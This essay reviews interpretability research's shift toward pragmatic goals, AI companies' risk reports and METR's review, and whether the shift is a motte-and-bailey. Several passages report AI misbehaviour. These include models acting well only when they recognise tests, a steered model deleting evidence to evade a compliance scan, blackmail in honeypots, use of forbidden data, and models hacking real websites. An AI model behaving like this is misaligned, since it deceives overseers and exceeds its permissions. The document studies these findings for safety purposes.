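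This kind of diagnosis depends on the prediction that malice and confusion leave different evidence that investigators can find. If they can, companies and governments will be better able to respond correctly to a warning sign. The team argues that this matters even to people who want to pause AI development, because decision-makers will want rigorous evidence before they take drastic action.

### How far to follow curiosity

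Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which then had five members, explored more freely. Nanda and colleagues describe the team as starting with an interesting question or behaviour and trying one tool after another until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the exploration.

The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when the team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. When they did, the model blackmailed more often. Optimising for more blackmail would have been a mistake, because a misbehaviour rate that researchers have deliberately pushed up is no longer a fair measure of the model. Several steering directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without increasing blackmail, so the researchers had to keep exploring. Having several directions to choose from is also a reason for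 caution, because the measured rate depends partly on which one the researchers choose.

Another project, led by Christina Lu, started from the question "What is the Assistant?" and ran for a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers eventually noticed that the main direction in which activations varied seemed to track the model's assistant persona. They could then test whether holding the model at the assistant end of that direction would make it harder for users to trick it into breaking its rules. A limit of two weeks and one extension might not have been enough to get that far. Nanda and colleagues accept that looser rules suit Lindsey's team, which has good judgement and early access to new models, but they doubt that most researchers have the same advantages.

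David Bau went further in *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), his reply to the pivot. He divides his academic lab's work into three areas: detecting gaps between what a model says and what it knows, helping people keep understanding the world as AI spreads, and basic science. He considers the second the most important, but his reply defends the third. AI has given people a second example of intelligence, one they can take apart, so questions about thinking, belief and meaning are now open to experiment. Bau thinks researchers should pursue them "even if there is no practical reason".

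Bau's model is Galileo, who showed Venice's senators that a telescope could pick out distant ships and then pointed it at the sky. A reader objected that this was not idle curiosity, because Galileo had been working on the great questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the passage.

Bau's argument for basic science is that neural networks can help answer general questions about minds, and it includes no claim about safety. It is therefore weaker than the science claim, which requires the understanding gained to help with alignment. Researchers could learn a great deal about meaning and belief from language models and still not know how to align one.

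### Ngo and Shah on science and engineering

In the comments under the announcement of the pivot, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that asking how each project will be useful within ten years steers people away from important discoveries. He said Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them. The examples are a little unfair, since we don't remember the curious people whose work led nowhere. Nanda and colleagues had conceded in advance that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, but they thought too many interpretability researchers were already doing it.

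Ngo then distinguished scientific attempts to make models more aligned from engineering ones. He also described work that no longer tries to align models and mainly produces evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. He saw ambitious interpretability as science. He thought pragmatic interpretability was nominally engineering but might in practice turn mostly into persuasion. For instance, stopping models from acting differently in tests could be a step towards fixing them or just a way to produce more convincing evidence.

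Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's wider safety team, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from engineering-type work. He added that "engineering", as Ngo used the term, covers much of what most people would call science. Shah thought that work such as monitoring models' reasoning and interpreting reasoning models could prevent a catastrophe.

They disagreed most about how much it matters to know in advance that an approach works. Ngo named two signs of science-type work. It could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and if it works, "we'll know in advance". The second sign is close to the assurance claim, so Ngo feared losing more than understanding. Shah accepted that the work he favours might solve the problem without anyone knowing in advance. Ngo thought relying on such work meant relying on luck, and he was unsure whether most of it did more good than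 harm. Shah expected it to reduce risk substantially overall. Neither produced evidence that could settle the disagreement.

### The case for continuing to reverse-engineer

Robert Wiblin wrote in his introduction to an interview with Nanda that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. In December 2025, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that such claims were exaggerated. He was giving his personal opinion, and he had two main reasons for continuing to pursue the vision.

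One argument for interpretability was that full understanding can expose mistakes that piecemeal testing misses. A programmer who looks for a bug by printing a few values at a time may build up a misleading picture of the program. With a debugger, which shows the program's internal state, the programmer may discover several false assumptions at once.

Gao's other reason was that AGI will probably look very different from current models. People who know why an alignment technique works can better judge which changes would break it. Nanda and colleagues start from the same premise but expect today's methods to remain useful when most of today's findings do not. Gao expects deep understanding to last longest and many pragmatic methods to break. Researchers could test these predictions by checking which older findings and methods still hold for newer models.

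Gao also denied that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can check an explanation of a feature by replacing the feature's real activity with the activity the explanation predicts and seeing whether the model still performs well. They can check a circuit by disabling everything outside it. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures available, so researchers use weaker measures and try to progress to stricter ones.

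He did see progress on those. In 2022 researchers traced a simple behaviour to more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. Gao's team has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it did so by training new models designed to be easier to interpret, which Gao acknowledges makes the comparison harder. He hopes the work will lead to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, from which researchers could learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

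One commenter asked what full understanding could mean, since nobody can hold every detail of a large model in their head. To answer even one question with certainty, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns the answer. If Gao would settle for more robust answers, the commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic.

Gao's approach depends on researchers being able to fully explain small networks and on the lessons carrying over to large ones. He grants that full understanding "might not even be possible". If it is possible, he thinks people who understand their alignment technique will either see it keep working or get some warning before it fails. That is more assurance than supporters of the other three activities offer, though he does not promise that anyone could certify a model.

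### DeepMind's position in 2026

The DeepMind team has since put more emphasis on understanding. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe its research as furthering "a scientific understanding of models" and using this to make them safer. The team still measures progress with proxy tasks. Its probes now form part of Google's defences against misuse of Gemini, a practical use that doesn't require understanding why the model behaves as it does. The team also investigates whether suspicious behaviour came from malign intent, which it now calls "model forensics". Shah and Farquhar write that alignment tests able to withstand a deceptive model would be hugely important but seem very intractable, and they do not suggest that certification is near.

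*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, June 2026) combines the pragmatic and scientific aims. It examines a model that drafts a whole block of text and revises it repeatedly. Between revisions, the model passes along vectors that people cannot read directly. If the vectors cannot be interpreted at all, the model can do up to 28.6 times as much hidden sequential computation as the ordinary Gemma model it was based on. The researchers cut the vectors down to the tokens that the model considered at least 3% likely, and the model did just as well on standard benchmarks. Most of these tokens were guesses at the final text or close to it. Counting them as readable reduces the ratio to 1.1.

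Engels and colleagues also used a proxy task to measure how much a monitor could learn from DiffusionGemma's written output, and found the model about as easy to monitor as ordinary Gemma. In exploratory case studies, they examined how it reasons, including cases where it did not work through a problem in chronological order. They think understanding such differences could help people predict the behaviour of similar but more powerful models, which is a version of the science claim. They warn that their reassuring results depend heavily on how DiffusionGemma's developers designed and trained it, and may not hold for later models.

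## What developers still claim from interpretability when releasing models

When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card describing the model and the tests the company ran on it. Since February 2026 it has also published Risk Reports, which cover all its current models and give its argument for how high the overall risk is. These documents show how much the company relies on interpretability.

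Anthropic still claims that interpretability can help assure safety, though less strongly than before. It treats findings from inside a model as evidence about whether the model is aligned, and it wants such work to become routine before releases. But these findings are a small part of the case for a model's safety, which rests mainly on how the model behaves, what it can do and how closely people monitor it.

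### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, on 100 honeypots, artificial scenarios that give a model the chance to do something unethical for its own benefit. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that the scenario looked like a test. Anthropic needed to know whether the new model behaved better or was only better at recognising tests.

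Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes several ways its researchers investigated this. One exaggerates the differences between two models. For each possible next token, a model produces a score, and the researchers calculated

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

where α sets how far to exaggerate. When they amplified the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4, the resulting model mentioned tests more often and earlier in its answers. In some scenarios it did so where Sonnet 4.5 itself had not. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 may recognise some tests without writing so.

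The researchers also used an SAE to compare the finished model with a copy saved earlier in training. Some features had become more active on tests of misalignment, including one labelled "Fake or suspicious content". A feature can be active without affecting what the model does, so they then used steering to test whether these features affected its behaviour.

They chose 14 directions that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were SAE features, and the other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. One of the four was the model's activations on a sentence about an AI undergoing testing minus its activations on a sentence about an AI talking to a user. They then steered the model away from each direction in turn, adjusting the strength by trial and error because too weak a push has no visible effect and too strong a push produces gibberish. They left out garbled responses.

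Every direction made the model mention tests less often, and some made it misbehave. The highest misbehavior rates on the honeypots were 8–9%, while most directions gave 1–5% or zero.

In one scenario, the model learned that a compliance scan might expose its misconduct and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Without steering, it emphatically refused to do so. After steering, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The refusal had not mentioned testing, so awareness of being tested may have influenced the model without it saying so. The steered model didn't reason about the deletion, which is unusual for misbehaviour in these scenarios. Anthropic thought the model might have been taking every available action without considering the ethics, or that steering might have slightly damaged its reasoning.

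The effect varied between tests:

| Test | How often Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested | Misbehaviour before steering | Highest rate after steering | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Nanda and colleagues accurately described a rise from 0% to roughly 8%, but this was the strongest effect on one test, and picking the worst of 14 directions tends to exaggerate the effect. The estimate is also imprecise, because if the 100 honeypots were a random sample of such scenarios, nine failures would be compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 16%. Sonnet 4's 11% falls within that range, so the honeypot results alone are not enough to establish that the steered model behaved better than its predecessor. The sabotage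 test is much better evidence of that.

Anthropic also steered the model in longer conversations, in which another AI tried to draw out bad behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the "Fake or suspicious content" feature, Sonnet 4.5 trained a system on user data marked "DO NOT USE" while acknowledging that this broke the rules. In these conversations, the model mostly misbehaved by going along with harmful instructions, and it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

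### What the steering result supported

Any strong steering might damage a model enough to make it misbehave. To check this, Anthropic steered with ten SAE features chosen at random. These reduced talk of tests less than the non-random steering did, and none led to a misaligned action. The check works best for the other SAE features, because the researchers matched the random features to them in strength but not to the four directions from prompt pairs.

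A direction might also combine awareness of tests with something like ethical behaviour, so that removing the direction would remove both. Anthropic could not rule this out but thought it less likely, because the prompt pairs did not mention good or bad conduct and the features did not appear to represent it.

The researchers then checked whether the features mattered without steering. They ran the earlier copy of the model ten times on each honeypot and excluded the runs in which its output mentioned being tested. Excluding such runs from the finished model would have left too little data. In the earlier copy's remaining runs, the activity of four features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance, so the features explain little of the variation in how the model normally behaves.

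The experiment is good evidence that awareness of testing improved Sonnet 4.5's results on some tests. It does not show that the model was scheming. Anthropic noted that recognising a test might just remind a model of its ethical principles. The 8–9% is also not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use, because the scenarios and the steering were artificial. Anthropic wrote that even perfectly understanding the model's behaviour in contrived tests would probably not be enough to give confidence about its behaviour in the real world.

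Anthropic found the results partly reassuring. Even after steering, Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved as well as or better than earlier Claude models. The earlier copy of Sonnet 4.5 had reacted more strongly to steering, so Anthropic concluded that later training had brought some real improvement. Based on all its evidence, the company judged Sonnet 4.5 very likely to be one of the most trustworthy systems yet released.

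This evidence compares Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4, so it suggests that releasing the newer model was acceptable only if releasing the older one was. If Anthropic had been wrong about Sonnet 4, a conclusion based on this comparison would repeat the mistake.

Anthropic recommended that audits of a model's internals become a standard part of safety testing before release. Its later system cards also treated evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as a reason for caution about behavioural tests. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the company declined to report full results for scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model's output had often identified the scenarios as tests, and Anthropic suspected that the model also detected tests without mentioning them. For Claude Sonnet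 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness had so far affected behaviour only modestly.

### How much the risk reports depend on internal evidence

Anthropic's assessments of misalignment risk have become less reassuring. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models, and wrote that it would need to make faster progress on safeguards. In August, it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*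 (2026).

Anthropic supported the August rating with eight main claims, none of them specifically about interpretability. It claimed, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that known misalignment would do little harm, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment.

The claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely has four supports: the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, and an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models. Evidence from the models' internals can enter the argument through the alignment assessment.

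Interpretability also has some bearing on covert capabilities. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that Anthropic's evidence on these capabilities is that its models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, and bad at leaving things out of their written reasoning or disguising what they do. But this evidence comes from tests, and a model that recognised the tests could hide its abilities. Mowshowitz thinks that natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English, provide some reassurance about this.

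The conclusion would probably survive without any of this internal evidence, because most of the reasons for it would remain, including the models' limited abilities and Anthropic's monitoring of how its staff use them. But Anthropic would have less reason to believe that good behaviour in tests reflected good behaviour elsewhere, so it should be less confident in the conclusion.

Anthropic gives interpretability a much bigger role in its definition of misalignment. It defines a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could influence the output and if a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find the computation unethical, illegal or otherwise objectionable. Anthropic suggests this understanding might come from "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". Most of the available evidence is about the model's behavior rather than these internal computations.

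That gap matters most if a model behaves well only in situations it classifies as tests. Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessment. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine the assessment quite a bit, and much more if the model is dangerous. His objection is reasonable, because a dangerous model has the strongest incentive to behave well in tests.

He also doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour through monitoring. Anthropic unintentionally gave models open internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and models hacked real websites in three incidents. The company discovered this only through a large review that it began after similar events at OpenAI.

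Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic had exposed its models' chains of thought to grading during training "quite a lot". Such training can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader. If it does, the written reasoning becomes less useful for monitoring, and evidence from activations becomes more valuable.

### METR's review

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

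By METR's reasoning, interpretability contributes very little to the overall verdict. If models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, the risk is low whatever their goals are, and showing this doesn't require looking inside them. This argument will weaken as models become more capable. Anthropic would then need much better evidence that its models are aligned than it has now, since METR found the current evidence inadequate.

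Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the company had withheld from the public. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

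METR should be able to investigate more deeply in future. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, which the October reviewers did not have.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify, and that when models do well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught them to game those tests. A risk rating of "low" is also hard to check, because there is no agreed result that would refute it.

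### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's interpretability team makes more modest claims than Anthropic. Even the probes Google uses against misuse of Gemini do not show whether Gemini itself is aligned.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended full reverse-engineering, but this was his personal opinion and did not commit the company to using interpretability when deciding whether to release a model.

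All three companies and Meta took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside AI companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The assessment concerned the risk of agents operating without permission, a narrower question than whether a model is safe to release.

### What Anthropic's policy now requires

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold at which its 2025 policy required an affirmative case. But it acknowledged that ruling out the threshold was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage.

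Two weeks later, on February 24, Anthropic introduced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The old policy had committed the company to reducing the risks from its models to acceptable levels regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic explained that one company might be unable to implement some of the stricter safeguards alone. The new policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow unilaterally. It also commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months.

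Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes interpretability in the company's plans for AI that could replace all its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic plans to conduct alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" and to test its auditing methods through adversarial red-teaming. The policy took effect on July 8 and was still current in early December.

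Under the recommendations on sabotage by misaligned models, developers should give a strong argument that their systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. At first, developers can rely heavily on their models' limited capabilities. Later they will probably need some combination of monitoring, restricted access and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive people. Interpretability, which the recommendations do not mention, could provide some of that evidence, but so could behavioural tests.

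In 2023 Anthropic suggested that ASL-4 might require a mechanistic demonstration of safety. Its 2026 policy calls for interpretability as part of an assessment but does not specify what that work has to show. This is clearly weaker, although the earlier wording was tentative.

The policy also requires Anthropic to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals. The company grades its progress towards them in public but does not treat them as hard commitments. Anthropic set October 1, 2026, as the target date for its main alignment goal. By then it aimed to have:

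- a systematic process for checking its training data against Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how it wants Claude to behave;
- alignment assessments that incorporate findings from interpretability research;
- evidence on how well its assessment methods work, from tests on intentionally misaligned models.

The date has passed, and it is unclear whether Anthropic considers the goal met. The company has used interpretability to assess models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5. The tests on misaligned models matter more for the assurance claim, because they could show what share of known flaws the methods catch.

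Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met another goal on October 6, almost three months early, by building an automated method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses, so failure would have been easy to recognise. The interpretability goal has no comparable standard, and Anthropic could meet it by including findings that reveal very little.

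### The status of the 2027 goal

In May 2026, Anthropic's Roadmap did not include Amodei's goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027, so the company had not promised to grade that goal there. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, Anthropic still has nearly 13 months to meet it.

The public evidence suggests that Anthropic has not reached the goal. In August, the company listed several limitations of its own argument, including that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts might be harder to find than it expected. METR has also expressed doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Both assessments cover all of Anthropic's methods, so they are only indirect evidence about its interpretability tools.

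For a direct test, researchers could run auditing games on many different flaws, with and without interpretability tools. They would need to include flaws that the tools' developers had not prepared for, and report how many flaws the tools helped to find and how many false alarms the tools raised. People could still disagree about the result, because Amodei never put numbers on the goal.

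## Whether the change of aim is a motte-and-bailey

People who call interpretability's change of aim a motte-and-bailey are accusing researchers of keeping the benefits of a bold claim while defending only a modest one. That is worse than lowering a claim in response to disappointing evidence, which is normal. The accusation is wrong about Neel Nanda, judging by his public statements, but it has some force against Anthropic. It fits the field as a whole only if researchers who openly disagree are treated as sharing one doctrine.

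### Shackel's castle

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel, in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), named the manoeuvre after a type of medieval castle. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, easy to defend but dark and damp. The bailey is the pleasant land around it, protected by little more than a ditch. The owners live in the bailey, retreat to the tower when seriously attacked, and move back out once the attackers give up. In an argument, the bailey is a claim that people want to make but can't defend well, and the motte is a duller claim they can defend.

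Shackel was attacking postmodernist philosophy, and he described several ways to build such a position. The simplest is to say something ambiguous. *The Social Construction of Reality* has a title that suggests people make the world, but the book soon explains that it means people's beliefs about the world. Another way is to redefine a word. Michel Foucault wrote that truth "is already power", which sounds like a startling discovery about truth. But he also defined "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Under that definition, his sentences are ordinary remarks about institutions.

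A single retreat from a bold claim is not enough to show that the change of aim is a motte-and-bailey. Shackel was describing a "systematic vacillation", in which people return to the bold claim whenever critics stop challenging it.

The term spread through blogs, helped by Scott Alexander's long explanation in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) on Slate Star Codex. By then many people were calling the motte-and-bailey a fallacy. Shackel corrected them on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, writing that a fallacy is a bad argument, whereas a motte-and-bailey doctrine is a set of claims. The doctrine makes certain fallacies easy to commit. In the crudest, "Motte, therefore Bailey", someone offers the evidence for the modest claim as if it supported the bold one.

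An interpretability researcher would commit this fallacy by arguing that people will be able to verify that a model is safe because they now understand some of its features. A milder version may be common. Barez and colleagues write that many earlier studies assume mechanistic understanding directly makes systems safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

Shackel also considered the defence that different people make the bold claim and the modest one. He accepted that this answers the charge of fallacy, because a fallacy has to occur within a single argument. But he thought the defence failed if those people had declared that they held the same doctrine, because some of them could then advance the bold claim "under the cover provided by others who defend the Motte".

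### Revision, disagreement and open ambition

Honest behaviour can look like a motte-and-bailey. A researcher may have revised their view, in which case they give up the bold claim, say so, and make only the modest claim from then on, including to funders. Researchers may also just disagree. Leo Gao still hopes for complete reverse-engineering and Nanda does not, so a critic who quotes Gao's ambition beside Nanda's caution has not shown that either of them switches between the two claims.

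A person can also hold both claims. A doctor might say that a drug relieves symptoms and that she hopes it will also cure the disease. She does nothing wrong as long as she doesn't present evidence of relief as evidence of a cure, or charge her patients for a cure.

The best way to tell these cases apart is to compare what a speaker tells critics with what the same speaker says when asking for support.

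### What Casper said to Ngo

Commenting on Segerie's attack on interpretability in August 2023, Richard Ngo called interpretability the "clear best bet" for developing a more principled understanding of how deep learning works, and wrote that "this by itself is sufficient to recommend it". He objected to judging new research by whether anyone could already foresee its uses, though he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably working on interpretability.

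Stephen Casper, who had written a series of posts on interpretability from an engineer's point of view, replied that Ngo's comment and similar arguments seemed to him like a motte-and-bailey. He agreed that understanding neural networks better would be great, but said that most of the leading research did not seem to be producing understanding that would be useful for safety any time soon. He therefore thought Ngo was talking past Segerie's criticisms.

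In the exchange between Casper and Ngo, the motte was that understanding neural networks would be valuable, and the bailey was that existing research was producing enough useful understanding to deserve its place in AI safety. Ngo had not promised that interpretability could verify a model's safety, and Casper did not accuse Ngo of promising it. The bailey is close to the science claim. A researcher who gives up on verification and says only that interpretability helps alignment therefore still has a claim to defend, because on Casper's view that claim needs evidence too.

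The word "understanding" makes it easy to shift from one claim to the other. Another reader of Segerie's post saw an equivocation in the idea that understanding what goes on inside a network provides safety. This reader wrote that some facts about a network's internals are crucial to its safety, but many more are irrelevant. A researcher who discovers how a model recognises curves understands the model better but has learned nothing about whether it would deceive anyone.

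Ngo replied that Segerie's post mixed sensible arguments with unjustified assertions and strawmen, and that people had very different standards for what counted as useful. He thought so many people worked on interpretability mainly because they saw no promising alternative. Casper called this reasonable and said he hoped the research would work out. He still worried that people had been making similar arguments for more than seven years, with too few successes for the effort. But he assumed that Ngo's view predicted slow progress, so he doubted that this was their main disagreement.

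Ngo does not seem to have been vacillating. In December 2025, he argued for scientific approaches whose success people could recognise in advance. This was a more demanding standard than his earlier one, and he mentioned that he "used to not care about this" and had changed his mind.

Casper was not asking researchers to give up basic science either. He had told the podcast AXRP in May 2023 that the field probably needed a mix of science and engineering. He wanted more engineering partly because powerful AI might arrive soon, in which case people would need tools that already worked.

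### A harsher charge against Anthropic

Casper went much further in May 2024, just after Anthropic published a paper on sparse autoencoders. In *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May* (Casper, 2024), he praised the paper's "brilliant experiments" but complained that "Motte and Bailey claims" oversold them. He was starting to wonder whether "safety washing", the use of safety research to look good, explained the team's agenda better than practical safety work did.

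One of his examples was the sentence "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models." On a weak reading, SAEs produce some interpretable features, and the paper's examples are enough to show this. On a strong reading, SAEs make large models interpretable in general, and showing that would require evidence about features that nobody had picked out for display. The book title in Shackel's example is ambiguous in the same way.

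Casper had tried to judge the paper fairly by publishing ten predictions about it earlier that month, each with a probability. The paper gained one point minus the assigned probability for each thing it achieved, and lost the assigned probability for each thing it didn't. It achieved three of the ten and scored −0.74. His probabilities therefore added up to 3.74, so the paper fell short of his expectations by less than one prediction. The three things it achieved were the only ones he had considered more likely than not.

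This is weak evidence of safety washing, since a sincere team could easily produce the result that an informed critic thought most likely. Casper made a better argument when he pointed out that the paper did not show that SAEs could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as existing methods could. He thought interpretability would have to compete on practical tasks like this to help with safety.

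A strongly worded claim can still have good evidence behind it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses a paper whose authors wrote of "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm, although, strictly speaking, their methods supported only a weaker claim. Several groups had replicated the findings, and the authors had made specific predictions that could have failed. The phrase was a convention that specialists know how to discount, but journalists and officials often don't.

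### The charge in full

Neither of Casper's charges was mainly about verification. A complete version of the charge that is about verification needs four premises:

- The claim that interpretability could verify a model's safety won money, recruits or public trust.
- When critics attack that claim, researchers defend only the claim that understanding models is useful.
- When researchers next want support, they make the bold claim again.
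- The same people do all of this, or people who hold the same doctrine.

The motte-and-bailey charge is correct only if all of these conditions hold. Researchers who never return to the bold claim have revised their view, and if separate groups make the two claims, they may only disagree with each other.

### Nanda

Nanda did once suggest that interpretability could provide some assurance. His list of 20 ways interpretability might help, to which Segerie's post began as a reply, included auditing models for deception. Nanda thought this might be possible even if researchers could only look at random parts of a model and identify the circuits or features there. His advocacy probably won the field some support. Wiblin credits him as one of the few people who did most to expand it from a handful of researchers to potentially hundreds in about five years. It is unclear how many of them joined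 because they hoped to verify models and how many because they found the work fascinating.

He also defends the field with a modest claim. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he told Wiblin that the argument he found most convincing was that people who understand something dangerous are probably safer than people who don't. Hardly anyone would dispute that, so it would make a good motte. But he immediately named particular uses that can fail, such as checking whether a model knows it is being tested and monitoring models with probes that take little compute.

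The charge fails because Nanda hasn't gone back to the bold claim. He told Wiblin that he saw no realistic prospect of the "robust guarantees" some people want. He said researchers would never understand so much of a model that the remainder was too small to contain deception. He once thought interpretability had a low chance of being "an incredibly big deal", and he now thinks it has a high chance of being "a medium big deal". When he asked listeners in the same conversation not to conclude that investment in the field should fall sharply, he based his appeal on the modest claim alone.

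He still hopes for a weaker form of assurance. He told Wiblin that if people get the early stages right, they can be "pretty confident" that a system isn't sabotaging them, though he was unsure whether that would help them trust the next generation. This confidence would come from several methods and is much less than a guarantee from interpretability, and he is open about the difference.

Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, credited Nanda for this openness. In the comments under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he thanked Nanda for the post and added, "Most people pivot quietly." He also called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a "genius worship culture" in the AI safety community, particularly around Chris Olah, for letting one approach dominate for years. He was surprised that many readers disagreed with the comment.

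Hendrycks was sceptical of interpretability before the pivot. He wrote that this scepticism had led him to leave it out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 agenda. Seven months before the pivot, he and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that years of effort had failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the approach rested on a flawed assumption.

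But a bet can be reasonable even when its failure is foreseeable. Nanda says he knew from the start that there was a good chance the ambitious version would fail. A project with a one-in-ten chance of a very large benefit will probably fail, and its failure doesn't show that people were wrong to try. Hendrycks has a stronger case about dominance, because a long shot is a poor use of most of a field's people. Nanda and colleagues partly agree. They cut back their own work on SAEs because the technique didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's investment in it.

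### Anthropic

Anthropic is a harder case because it makes both ambitious and modest claims for interpretability. In April 2025 Amodei wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" that people could succeed at interpretability before models became overwhelmingly powerful, and he set the company's goal for 2027. The safety case in Anthropic's 2026 release documents depends only slightly on interpretability, and Lindsey now describes his team's work as present-day safety and basic science.

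Anthropic has used the bold claim to seek support. Amodei argued for export controls on chips partly because they would give interpretability more time. Casper complained that Anthropic and its staff promoted every new interpretability paper with a flurry of posts, and he suspected the company of arranging a *New York Times* article to coincide with the May 2024 paper. A commenter who thought Casper was too harsh replied that eye-catching results were important for building excitement about the field. That is a fair defence of publicity, but in making it the commenter conceded that the publicity was meant to win support.

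Anthropic's defenders answer criticism by pointing to its caveats, which are real. One defender quoted Olah, who had told the *New York Times* that many other challenges remained but that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock." Cautious and hopeful readers will remember different halves of that sentence. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* points out that Anthropic's paper on natural language autoencoders, the tools that translate activations into English, also warns that the tool could describe structure that isn't present in the activation at all. That is a serious warning, and researchers who were only trying to impress people would have left it out.

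The order of events gives the charge some support. In May 2024 Casper accused Anthropic of overselling, and within a year its chief executive, Amodei, had made the company's firmest claim yet. But Amodei set a date for the goal, which someone trying to avoid being proved wrong would be unlikely to do. His words "reliably" and "most" still leave room for the kind of retreat Shackel found in Foucault. Anthropic could miss the goal as most people understood it and then explain that "most model problems" meant most of the problems it had looked for.

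Amodei makes bolder claims than his researchers do, but that is a weak defence because Anthropic publishes and promotes both and is answerable for the overall impression. A better defence is that a company can openly have high hopes and modest results, and the record so far fits that description at least as well as it fits a motte-and-bailey. Anthropic's response to its own deadline will be better evidence. If it misses the goal and says so, it will have revised its view. The critics will have been right if it instead says that it only ever promised scientific insight, then goes back to talking about brain scans when it next wants something from governments.

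### The field as a whole

Nobody speaks for interpretability as a field. Barez and colleagues describe one group that wants useful safety interventions without complete understanding, and another that wants a complete causal account even if it takes a lot of resources. David Bau would pursue some questions that have no practical purpose. These researchers argue with each other in public, which suggests that the change of aim is not a coordinated retreat.

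By Shackel's test, interpretability researchers would still be open to the charge if they all accepted one doctrine. The best candidate is that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer. But someone can accept this and reject the claim that interpretability can verify safety, as Nanda does. The field therefore has no shared claim about verification that could serve as the bailey.

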